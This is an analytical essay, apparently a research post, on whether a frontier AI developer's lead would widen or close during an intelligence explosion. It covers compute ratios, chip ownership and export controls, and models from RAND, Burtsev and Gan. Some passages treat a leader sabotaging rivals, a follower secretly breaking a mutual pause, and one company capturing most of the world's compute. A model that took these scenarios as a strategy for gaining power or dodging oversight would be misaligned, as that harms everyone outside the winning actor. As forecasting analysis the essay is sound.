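If the follower has exactly the compute in the middle column, it stays behind the leader by a constant ratio, 1.3 in the top row and 16 in the bottom row. Its lag in months shrinks towards zero as both approach the asymptote. If it has any more compute, it overtakes the leader.

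The time it needs to overtake is simple to work out:

months to overtake = time lead / (c^λ − 1)

With twice the compute, the follower covers 1.68 months of the leader's path every month, so it gains 0.68 months on the leader each month and closes a three-month gap in 4.4 months. It gains at this rate at any point on the curve, but near the asymptote the leader is about to finish.

A compute advantage must come early to matter. A government that doubled its favoured company's chips a year before the asymptote could change the winner, but if the same chips came six months later, the leader would already have reached whatever level settles the contest. If AI improves in rounds with a minimum length, the follower has more time to use its chips.

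The early figures also depend less on the assumed λ. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the follower needs 1.1 to 1.3 times the leader's compute at 24 months, and 4 to 16 times at 4 months.

### Do experiments limit progress?

Suppose the leader's AI is eight times as efficient as the follower's, but the follower has twice as many chips. The leader can then run four times as many AI researchers, say 100 against 25, while the follower can run twice as many experiments, say 20 against 10.

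If researchers and experiments are perfect substitutes, one can replace the other, and research output is their sum. The leader produces 110 and the follower 45, so the leader moves 2.4 times as fast. If they are perfect complements, each researcher needs an experiment to get anything done, and output is the smaller of the two numbers. The leader then produces 10, with 90 of its AI researchers idle, and the follower produces 20.

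Doubling a developer's chips lets it run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so chips are valuable whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements. The dispute is about how much a developer gains from having better AI. If researchers can substitute well for experiments, skill in software can make up for a shortage of chips. If the two are strong complements, it can't, and the developer with the most chips eventually wins. In that case, the leader's better AI would also stop speeding up its research, so the capability ratio would probably shrink even between developers with equal compute.

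Those who expect research effort to substitute well for compute argue that AI researchers could get by with fewer and smaller experiments if they chose them more carefully. Sceptics reply that people can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, and that the important tests need a lot of compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. They inferred σ from how the laboratories responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a laboratory responds by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes.

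They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then fitted two models to the same data:

- **The raw-compute model** counts all research compute equally. It gives σ = 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. Researchers and compute look like good substitutes.
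- **The frontier-experiments model** counts how many experiments the laboratory could run at the size of its newest models. It gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

The estimates conflict because compute became cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Meanwhile, the share of spending that went to compute rose. In the raw-compute model, this means laboratories bought more of something that had become cheaper, while in the frontier-experiments model, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

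I put little weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed, in which case Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

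A better test would be whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible. Forethought replies that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power. That wouldn't solve the problem, because the same algorithms would also let the developer train a more capable model, and the experiments would have to grow to match it.

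But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of the full scale were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed gain like that wouldn't remove the limit computing power puts on research for long, but an AI that kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests might remove it for longer.

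The answer probably also depends on the kind of research. A developer can check quickly whether new code makes a model run faster, but testing a new architecture may require a training run that uses a lot of computing power. A leader with few chips could then lose its advantage in research that needs large training runs, while keeping it in research that needs only quick tests.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary the labour and compute that research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If twice the compute helped almost as much as both, a follower with more chips would have good reason to be optimistic about catching up.

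### Which developers have the most chips?

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the newest available for all five developers.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Relative to Anthropic |
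|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 0.8 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.5 times |

Anthropic took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, although it had used only about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025. Having the most compute evidently doesn't guarantee having the best model. If Anthropic were three months ahead and still had about two thirds as much compute, OpenAI's extra compute would roughly offset the lead a year before the asymptote, but would not be enough six months before it.

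The proportions may well have changed. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic has also been buying more. These figures include compute used to serve customers, so they don't show which developer has the most for research.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. If Google thought an intelligence explosion had begun, it could give DeepMind more of its own chips, as far as its contracts allowed.

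### China and the export controls

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies together owned about 14 times as much.

With λ = 0.75, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need almost six months to match one month of the leader's progress. Yet Chinese models have been only seven months behind on average since 2023. Copying has probably made up much of the difference. The ownership figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and much of the American total doesn't go to frontier AI.

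The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell its Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. In January 2026, it began considering sales of the older H200 chip case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include outside testing and a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers.

China has also restricted imports, to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so these chips amount to about as much compute as SpaceXAI used in December 2025. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter.

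Two days later, an American rule on renting chips took effect. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly that of 760 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already in a foreign data centre if the owner later rents them to a Chinese company.

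Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because buyers might pass them on. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

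Some restricted chips have reached China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

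But Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

Export controls have a larger effect the later an intelligence explosion begins. At first they mainly slow the growth of China's computing power, because they don't remove chips already there. If American developers quadrupled their compute every year and Chinese developers doubled theirs, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would double every year. The rule on renting could take effect faster, because a Chinese company can lose access to rented chips at once.

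### Can a leader turn its lead into more chips?

Cunningham and colleagues say that individual companies are already turning better AI into more money for chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend comes from investors. A leader can therefore buy chips with money raised on its expected earnings.

This could also keep Chinese developers behind. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

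But three months is a short time to gain an advantage in chips. Suppose a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and its rival's grows threefold. If they start with equal compute, the leader has only about 7% more after three months, which makes its research 5% faster. After a year it has a third more, and its research is 24% faster.

New construction is slower still. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Any feedback from AI to chip production, which RAND includes in its model, would therefore matter mainly in a longer race.

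A leader can get chips faster by renting existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses. If the leader's AI makes each chip more productive, the leader can afford to outbid other users. Even a rival may be willing to rent out chips, since SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a rival might be less willing once it thought the renter was about to gain a permanent lead.

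The fastest way for a developer to get more research compute is to use chips that now serve customers, but it would lose the income from those customers. If OpenAI still split its compute as it did in 2025, it could double its research compute almost at once, but its rivals could also shift their chips to research.

Followers face the same construction delays as the leader. A company or government that plans to catch up by building data centres has to order the chips and secure the electricity well before the acceleration starts. If it waits until the leader is visibly pulling away, it will have to rely on chips it can rent or divert from other uses.

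## What do models of competing developers predict?

Most formal models of competing developers predict that the gap will widen if a lead reinforces itself faster than knowledge spreads to rivals. The modellers had to assume both rates, so their models are more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for forecasting it. The most detailed, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, also describes how a lead could keep growing without an intelligence explosion.

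### RAND's model of two economies

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models a leading economy and a follower. He tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their technology (Δx), how widely they deploy AI (Δz) and how much hardware they have to run it (Δh). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0.7 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

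Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

- **Technology:** dΔx/dt = φ + λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh). The gap grows or shrinks by itself at the rate λ_x. It also grows because the leader learns from running AI more widely (β), as far as its hardware allows.
- **Deployment:** dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0). Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), while imitation and saturated markets shrink the gap (λ_z). If deployment outgrows hardware, the shortage slows it (τ).
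- **Hardware:** dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh. The income gap, Δy, pays for more hardware (μ), while the follower's own building erodes the advantage (λ_h).

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that fades after a few months. After that, the other terms determine whether the gaps close. For example, if λ_x were −0.14 and nothing else affected technology, the technology gap would halve every five years.

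The gaps can grow without limit in three ways:

- **Technology reinforces itself.** This happens when λ_x is above 0, which is how RAND represents an intelligence explosion.
- **Deployment and learning reinforce each other.** Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology. With plentiful hardware, the gaps grow if βρ > λ_x λ_z, even when λ_x and λ_z are both negative. The left side measures the strength of the loop, and the right side measures diffusion and saturation.
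- **The leader reinvests its income in hardware.** When hardware is scarce, the gaps grow if βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ). A shortage of hardware can then protect the leader, because the leader can afford to relieve its own shortage faster.

In this model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for divergence. RAND's illustrative scenarios show how the conditions work together. The products in the table follow from the parameter values RAND chose.

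| Scenario | Learning loop: βρ against λ_x λ_z | Reinvestment loop: βμ against λ_x(λ_h + μ) | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.063 | 0.0005 against 0.060 | The follower soon draws level |
| Stable gap | 0.080 against 0.023 | 0.010 against 0.015 | A lasting but limited gap |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The gap explodes, although λ_x is −0.2 |

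In the stable-gap scenario, the learning loop would be strong enough for divergence if hardware were plentiful, but hardware runs short and the leader reinvests too little to get around the shortage. Scarce hardware slows even the flywheel, whose gap in logarithms would take about four and a half years to double, instead of about one year with plentiful hardware.

### How often did the gap explode?

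RAND simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates of a software explosion |
| λ_z, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λ_h, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
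| μ, reinvestment | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending at the low end, wartime mobilisation at the high end |
| β and ρ, learning and use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to cover weak and strong shortages |

The next table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent 10% of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

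| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changed how often the economies converged. They converged in 20% to 24% of runs in every row. A head start can't change whether the equations lead to convergence or divergence.

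These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities, because RAND's ranges make divergence likely. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have assumed an intelligence explosion, since five eighths of the range for λ_x is above zero. Nearly four in five of these runs (1,942) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in 18 (82) of the other 1,500 or so. An explosion was therefore almost necessary for an extreme gap within 20 years, though it may not be necessary for divergence.

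Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82 runs, and the learning loop alone drove the other two. The loop seldom got that far by itself because wider deployment soon used up the available hardware.

A little under half of the runs without an explosion still diverged, but the gap was often small. Across all runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

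Even with an explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to open, and longer without one. This is much slower than in the software explosions discussed earlier. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, a small gap between two developers' values of log A grows at (r − 1) times the growth rate of A. At r = 1.5 and today's tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that rate would be about 1.15 per year, more than twice the highest λ_x that RAND allowed.

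RAND's upper limit is lower partly because it already allows for copying. RAND assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives diffusion. These assumptions give 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. If copying removed half as much of the advantage, five eighths would survive and the limit would be about 1.3.

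### Can the follower stop a growing gap?

RAND also reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, this time with the follower intervening once the leader's income was five times the follower's. In one strategy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and hardware supplies and slows the leader's research. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for instance through technical standards and limits on government purchases. The table shows how often each strategy kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

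| Runs | Strategy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| With an intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Without one | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Without one | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by a little over a year with an intelligence explosion and by about seven years without one. Starting earlier helped, and with an explosion, strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of cases if the follower used it early enough.

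RAND concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. Its results support this best when there is an intelligence explosion. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

The policies' poor results against an explosion depend partly on the size of the effects the simulation gives them. Medium denial lowered λ_x by 0.04, while positive values of λ_x went up to 0.5 and averaged about 0.25, so the leader's technology usually kept reinforcing itself. A policy with a much larger effect on copying or research might work better. But the simulation imposes these policies at no cost to the follower, and it isn't clear how an economy with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's hardware.

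### What the linear model leaves out

RAND's model assumes constant catch-up rates, which may be its largest simplification. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it may close a larger share of the gap each year than one that has nearly caught up. Suppose λ_x starts at 0.2 but falls by 0.1 for every unit by which the technology gap grows. Without the other feedbacks, the gap would stop growing at 2, when the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. RAND acknowledges in a note that stronger catch-up at larger gaps would keep the gap finite, though it expects the final gap to be very large.

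The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. If people remained important to production, the same lead in deployment would usually add less to income at first. RAND also models imperfect substitution and finds that divergence is still possible, but that its speed and size depend on how much AI each economy already uses.

National income is also a poor guide to gaps between companies during a fast explosion. A leading company could pull far ahead in AI research while its home country's income barely changed. The hardware equation is easier to apply to companies, since AI developers also use their income to buy chips.

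RAND's claim that an explosion is sufficient for divergence is true almost by definition. The rate λ_x combines the leader's ability to improve its own technology with the follower's ability to copy it. A positive λ_x therefore means that improvement already outpaces copying. AI could speed up research enormously in both economies while λ_x stayed negative.

### Burtsev's network of developers

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models self-improvement and copying separately. He starts with a single developer and defines a reproduction number, which is similar to the number of people that each infected person infects in an epidemic:

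R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much research productivity rises as AI improves, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI could make research 3% more productive, but only half of this gain reaches the next system, and progress gets 1% harder. R is then 1.5. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles when R is above 1, but its effect fades when R is below 1.

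Burtsev's R measures whether feedback amplifies improvements, not how fast AI is progressing. In his basic model, more chips and staff speed up research without changing R. A developer could therefore progress quickly with R below 1, or pass 1 without visibly accelerating at first. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast feedback can amplify gains. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however productive the research is.

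For several developers, Burtsev replaces R with a matrix, K. The entry K_ij measures how much an improvement at developer j helps research at developer i, relative to how quickly progress gets harder for i. Each diagonal entry is a developer's own reproduction number. Improvements amplify across the network if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, which can happen even if every diagonal entry is below 1.

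In a simple example with two identical developers and negligible delays, the network's reproduction number is each developer's own reproduction number plus the transfer from the other. A small gap between them grows only if each developer's own number minus the transfer is above 1.

| Own reproduction number | Transfer from the other developer | Network | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1: improvements amplify | 0.1: shrinks |
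| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3: improvements amplify | 1.1: grows |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7: improvements amplify | 0.7: shrinks |

In the bottom row, each developer could sustain an explosion alone, but the gap between them closes because each benefits so much from the other's work. Self-amplifying research therefore widens the gap only if it outweighs both the increasing difficulty of progress and the help each developer gets from its rival. In RAND's terms, λ_x would be positive only in the middle row.

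### Closed laboratories and open ecosystems

Burtsev uses the matrix to compare three environments. He measures how long the first developer in each takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) and then superintelligence.

| Environment | Research effort | Delay before an improvement speeds up research | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
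|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 while the others start below 1, so their capabilities gradually diverge. In the open ecosystem, every developer's own reproduction number is below 1, but they learn so much from one another that improvements amplify across the group. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed laboratories take, despite less research effort and longer delays.

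Openness might therefore keep developers closer together while making the whole field progress faster. A government that restricted the exchange of ideas to protect its leading company's advantage could slow that company down too, if the company had been learning from its rivals. The further ahead the company was, the less it would lose, because it would have less to learn from them.

The exact times deserve little weight, because Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different possibilities and didn't estimate them from data. In his single-developer runs, raising a from 0.5 to 15 cuts the time between AGI and superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months. The difference between 6.1 and 2.8 years is small compared with that range. The times are also only for the first developer to cross each threshold, so they don't show how far behind the others are.

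### When the leader slows down

The models discussed so far assume that both sides keep advancing. Gan asks what happens if the leader deliberately slows down or stops. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is much slower than the leader's, so the follower can get close by copying but struggles to pass the leader.

The leader stays in front if it puts 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it puts in 0.5% while also spending more on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Once in front, the follower has no one to copy. In one run, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower secretly passes it, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts.

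A follower with more research capacity of its own would catch up much faster. If the follower in Gan's model had as much compute as the leader, it would close a six-month gap with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without copying. It would need less than six months because both countries have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

Gan also considers a pause by both countries. The capability gap between them stays the same, but the follower could close it faster the longer the pause lasts, because its supply of chips keeps growing. If it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it could catch up in 12 months. After a one-year pause it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after a two-year pause in 5.7 months.

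The countries then need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after about 19 months, this monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost delays that point to about 32 months. These figures depend on the values he assigned to survival and strategic control, which he didn't estimate.

### Do followers catch up in practice?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, make more optimistic assumptions about followers. In their model, any number of developers invest in skills such as coding and mathematics, and each wants to beat its rivals in direct comparisons at the lowest cost. Investment has diminishing returns, so under certain conditions a developer that is behind in a skill can improve it more cheaply than the leader can. The gaps then shrink towards zero. But the model leaves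 out the main reason to expect an explosion to widen the gaps, which is that better AI speeds up research.

Raman and colleagues also studied ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Their data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a skill, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more in that skill. This held after they accounted for each developer's usual performance and for general progress in each quarter. Measurement noise alone didn't seem to explain the result.

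The top models' ratings have also moved closer together. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-ranked model shrank by 66%. These are yearly catch-up rates of about −0.35 and −0.5. The fastest technological catch-up rate in RAND's simulations was −0.30, so the simulations may not include fast enough catch-up.

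But this comparison is loose. The tenth-ranked model in 2026 may not come from the same company as the one in 2024, and a larger number of good developers would narrow the gaps between ranks even if no particular follower caught up. People may be unable to tell which of two very good answers is better, which would also narrow the gaps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models came no closer to the leader between October 2025 and May 2026.

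Overall ratings can also hide a gap in research ability. Raman and colleagues found that Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics, which matter more for AI research.

Raman and colleagues found the strongest catch-up among the weaker models. This hints that catch-up rates rise with the size of the gap, as RAND's note suggests they might. If that continued during an intelligence explosion, the gap would eventually stop growing.

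### Where the models agree

In the RAND, Burtsev and Gan models, the future gap depends heavily on how much a follower learns from the leader. In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, or 15 months if it copies at half the rate. In Burtsev's, more sharing can turn a growing gap into a shrinking one without reducing any developer's own ability to improve AI. Measuring how much followers learn from leaders would therefore help forecasters more than estimating today's lead more precisely.

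In these models, the leader does not decide how much to share as its lead grows. RAND's catch-up rates and Gan's diffusion rate stay fixed, and Burtsev sets the degree of openness for each scenario in advance. If a real leader began to keep its best AI systems to itself, a model fitted to today's catch-up rates would underestimate how far the gap could widen.

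## What could close the gap after the fastest phase?

A gap that opens during an intelligence explosion closes if the leader hits a limit and the followers keep advancing towards it. The gap can reopen if a developer, perhaps not the former leader, finds a way past the limit. People can also close a gap deliberately, by slowing the leader down or merging rival projects.

### How a ceiling closes a gap

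Suppose two developers follow the same S-shaped curve three months apart, with t in months:

log₁₀ capability = 6/(1 + e^(−t/2))

Capability rises a millionfold from the bottom of the curve to the top. At the start of the table, the leader improves about tenfold a year, which is today's pace. Its peak pace is nine times that pace.

| Month | Leader's progress, in factors of ten | Follower's progress | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
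|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 times |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 35 times |
| 8.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 140 times |
| 11 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 35 times |
| 14 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 times |
| 17 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 times |

The follower is still three months behind at the end, but the ratio falls because the leader has almost stopped improving while the follower is still improving quickly.

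The leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for about eight months. To stay ahead, it has to use that time to gain an advantage that outlasts its software lead. It could look for a way past the ceiling, buy chips, or try to hold the follower back, for example by sabotage.

Buying chips at an ordinary pace wouldn't be enough to preserve the leader's advantage. If the leader's stock grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, the leader has only 21% more chips after eight months. Once both developers reach the same software ceiling, only that lead in chips remains of the 140-fold advantage. The leader would keep more if it had a secret method that raised its own ceiling, but only until the follower found or stole the method.

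### What sets the ceiling?

One possible ceiling is the physical limit on how efficient software can be on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought estimates this limit by comparing AI with human learning. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, it will be about five factors of ten less efficient than a human, who learns with about 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought guesses that after matching human efficiency, software could improve by another seven factors of ten, with very wide uncertainty. The curve above covers only half of these 12 factors of ten.

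A minimum generation time, by contrast, stops the capability gap from growing but doesn't close it.

Developers might also exhaust their current approach to AI long before they reach a physical limit. In Burtsev's model, each research paradigm has its own limit, and progress gets harder as developers approach it. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number falls to about 0.75 by the time a developer is halfway to the limit, so improvements no longer amplify themselves. If a breakthrough then doubled the limit, his equations would put the number at about 2.2, and the explosion would restart. Burtsev thinks several such bursts could follow one another as developers discover and exhaust new paradigms.

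Genewein and colleagues also treat paradigm shifts as one of the main routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They think the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, or progress could continue well beyond human level. But they note that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs as large as the Transformer. If that continues, progress may never reach a clear plateau during which followers can catch up.

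### Who would find the next paradigm?

A leader that reaches the plateau first can also start looking for the next paradigm first. How much this helps depends on how long the search takes. The table assumes that the leader has a three-month head start and that each developer's monthly chance of success is constant.

| Leader's average search time | Chance the leader finds it first, equal search speeds | Same, if the follower searches twice as fast |
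|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 97% |
| 3 months | 82% | 75% |
| 12 months | 61% | 48% |
| 24 months | 56% | 41% |

If the search is short, the old leader will probably lead the next phase too. If it takes a year or more, the three-month head start matters little, and a follower with more chips or better researchers is more likely to lead. The leader could improve its odds by starting the search during the eight months when its AI is far ahead, but it would have to take AI researchers away from the current paradigm while work on it was still producing gains.

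A new paradigm might also need different resources. It would favour whoever had the most chips if it relied on enormous experiments, or the most robots if it learned from robots.

### From software to chips and factories

If algorithms stopped improving, AI could still improve through more and better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold, which together increase total computing power 3.75-fold a year. At that pace, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower.

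But the wait for hardware could be long. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the available infrastructure supports only twice what AGI needs. The developer therefore has to wait for its infrastructure to grow 50-fold. That takes more than 15 years at the growth rate Burtsev assumes, or about three years at 3.75-fold a year. Either wait is far longer than the gaps between today's leading developers, so followers would have plenty of time to reach the same level of software.

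Forethought describes three ways the shift to hardware could go:

- **Gradual:** AI doesn't accelerate through software or chip design alone. A full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
- **Bumpy:** A software explosion slows down after about three factors of ten. Explosions that depend on better chips or more factories start later and fairly slowly.
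- **Rapid:** A software explosion covers at least six factors of ten within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so the next explosion begins before progress has noticeably slowed.

In the bumpy case, the followers reach the software plateau and the competition starts again with hardware. In the rapid case, the leader could enter the next phase before the followers catch up.

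### Does hardware spread power more widely?

Forethought thinks a software explosion could concentrate power in one company, while a full-stack explosion would spread power out because it also needs mines, power stations, construction firms and robot factories. No single company owns all of these, so the owners of each could demand a share of the benefits.

Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage in this last phase because they can keep savings high and build with fewer regulatory obstacles. China already has a large industrial base, so it might lead in factories despite being behind in software.

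Spreading power across more countries wouldn't necessarily make them equal. If a full-stack explosion eventually doubled output every month, a group of countries three months ahead would produce eight times as much as its rivals. The widest gap might then be between industrial blocs, with several companies in each.

### Could the software leader capture the next phase?

The leader would benefit most if its AI designed much better chips and it then got nearly all of the new ones. Forethought estimates that factories can start making a new design within weeks and would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. In eight months, they would make a little under 60% of that number. If the new chips were ten times as good and the leader got all of them, it would own about 85% of the world's computing power.

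But the factories' owners would have little reason to sell everything to one customer. A follower three months behind could soon offer them an equally good design, and they would probably prefer several customers. AI may also take longer to master chip-making than AI research. Forethought points out that much chip-making knowledge passes between specialists outside the AI companies, and that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

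Anthropic is an example of a software leader that depends on other companies for its chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic was using chips from Google and Amazon, and was considering making its own but had no dedicated team. Designing an advanced chip costs around half a billion dollars, a tiny fraction of the roughly $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on compute, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic could easily pay for a design, but it would still need another company's factory to make the chips.

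A software leader could therefore dominate the hardware phase if that phase began within months, or if a government gave the leader priority at the factories. If the two phases were years apart, the leader would probably have to share the gains with its suppliers and compete with followers whose software had caught up.

### The pauses of 2026

A leader can also stop before it reaches a ceiling. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it should have as its models become more dangerous. The old version committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

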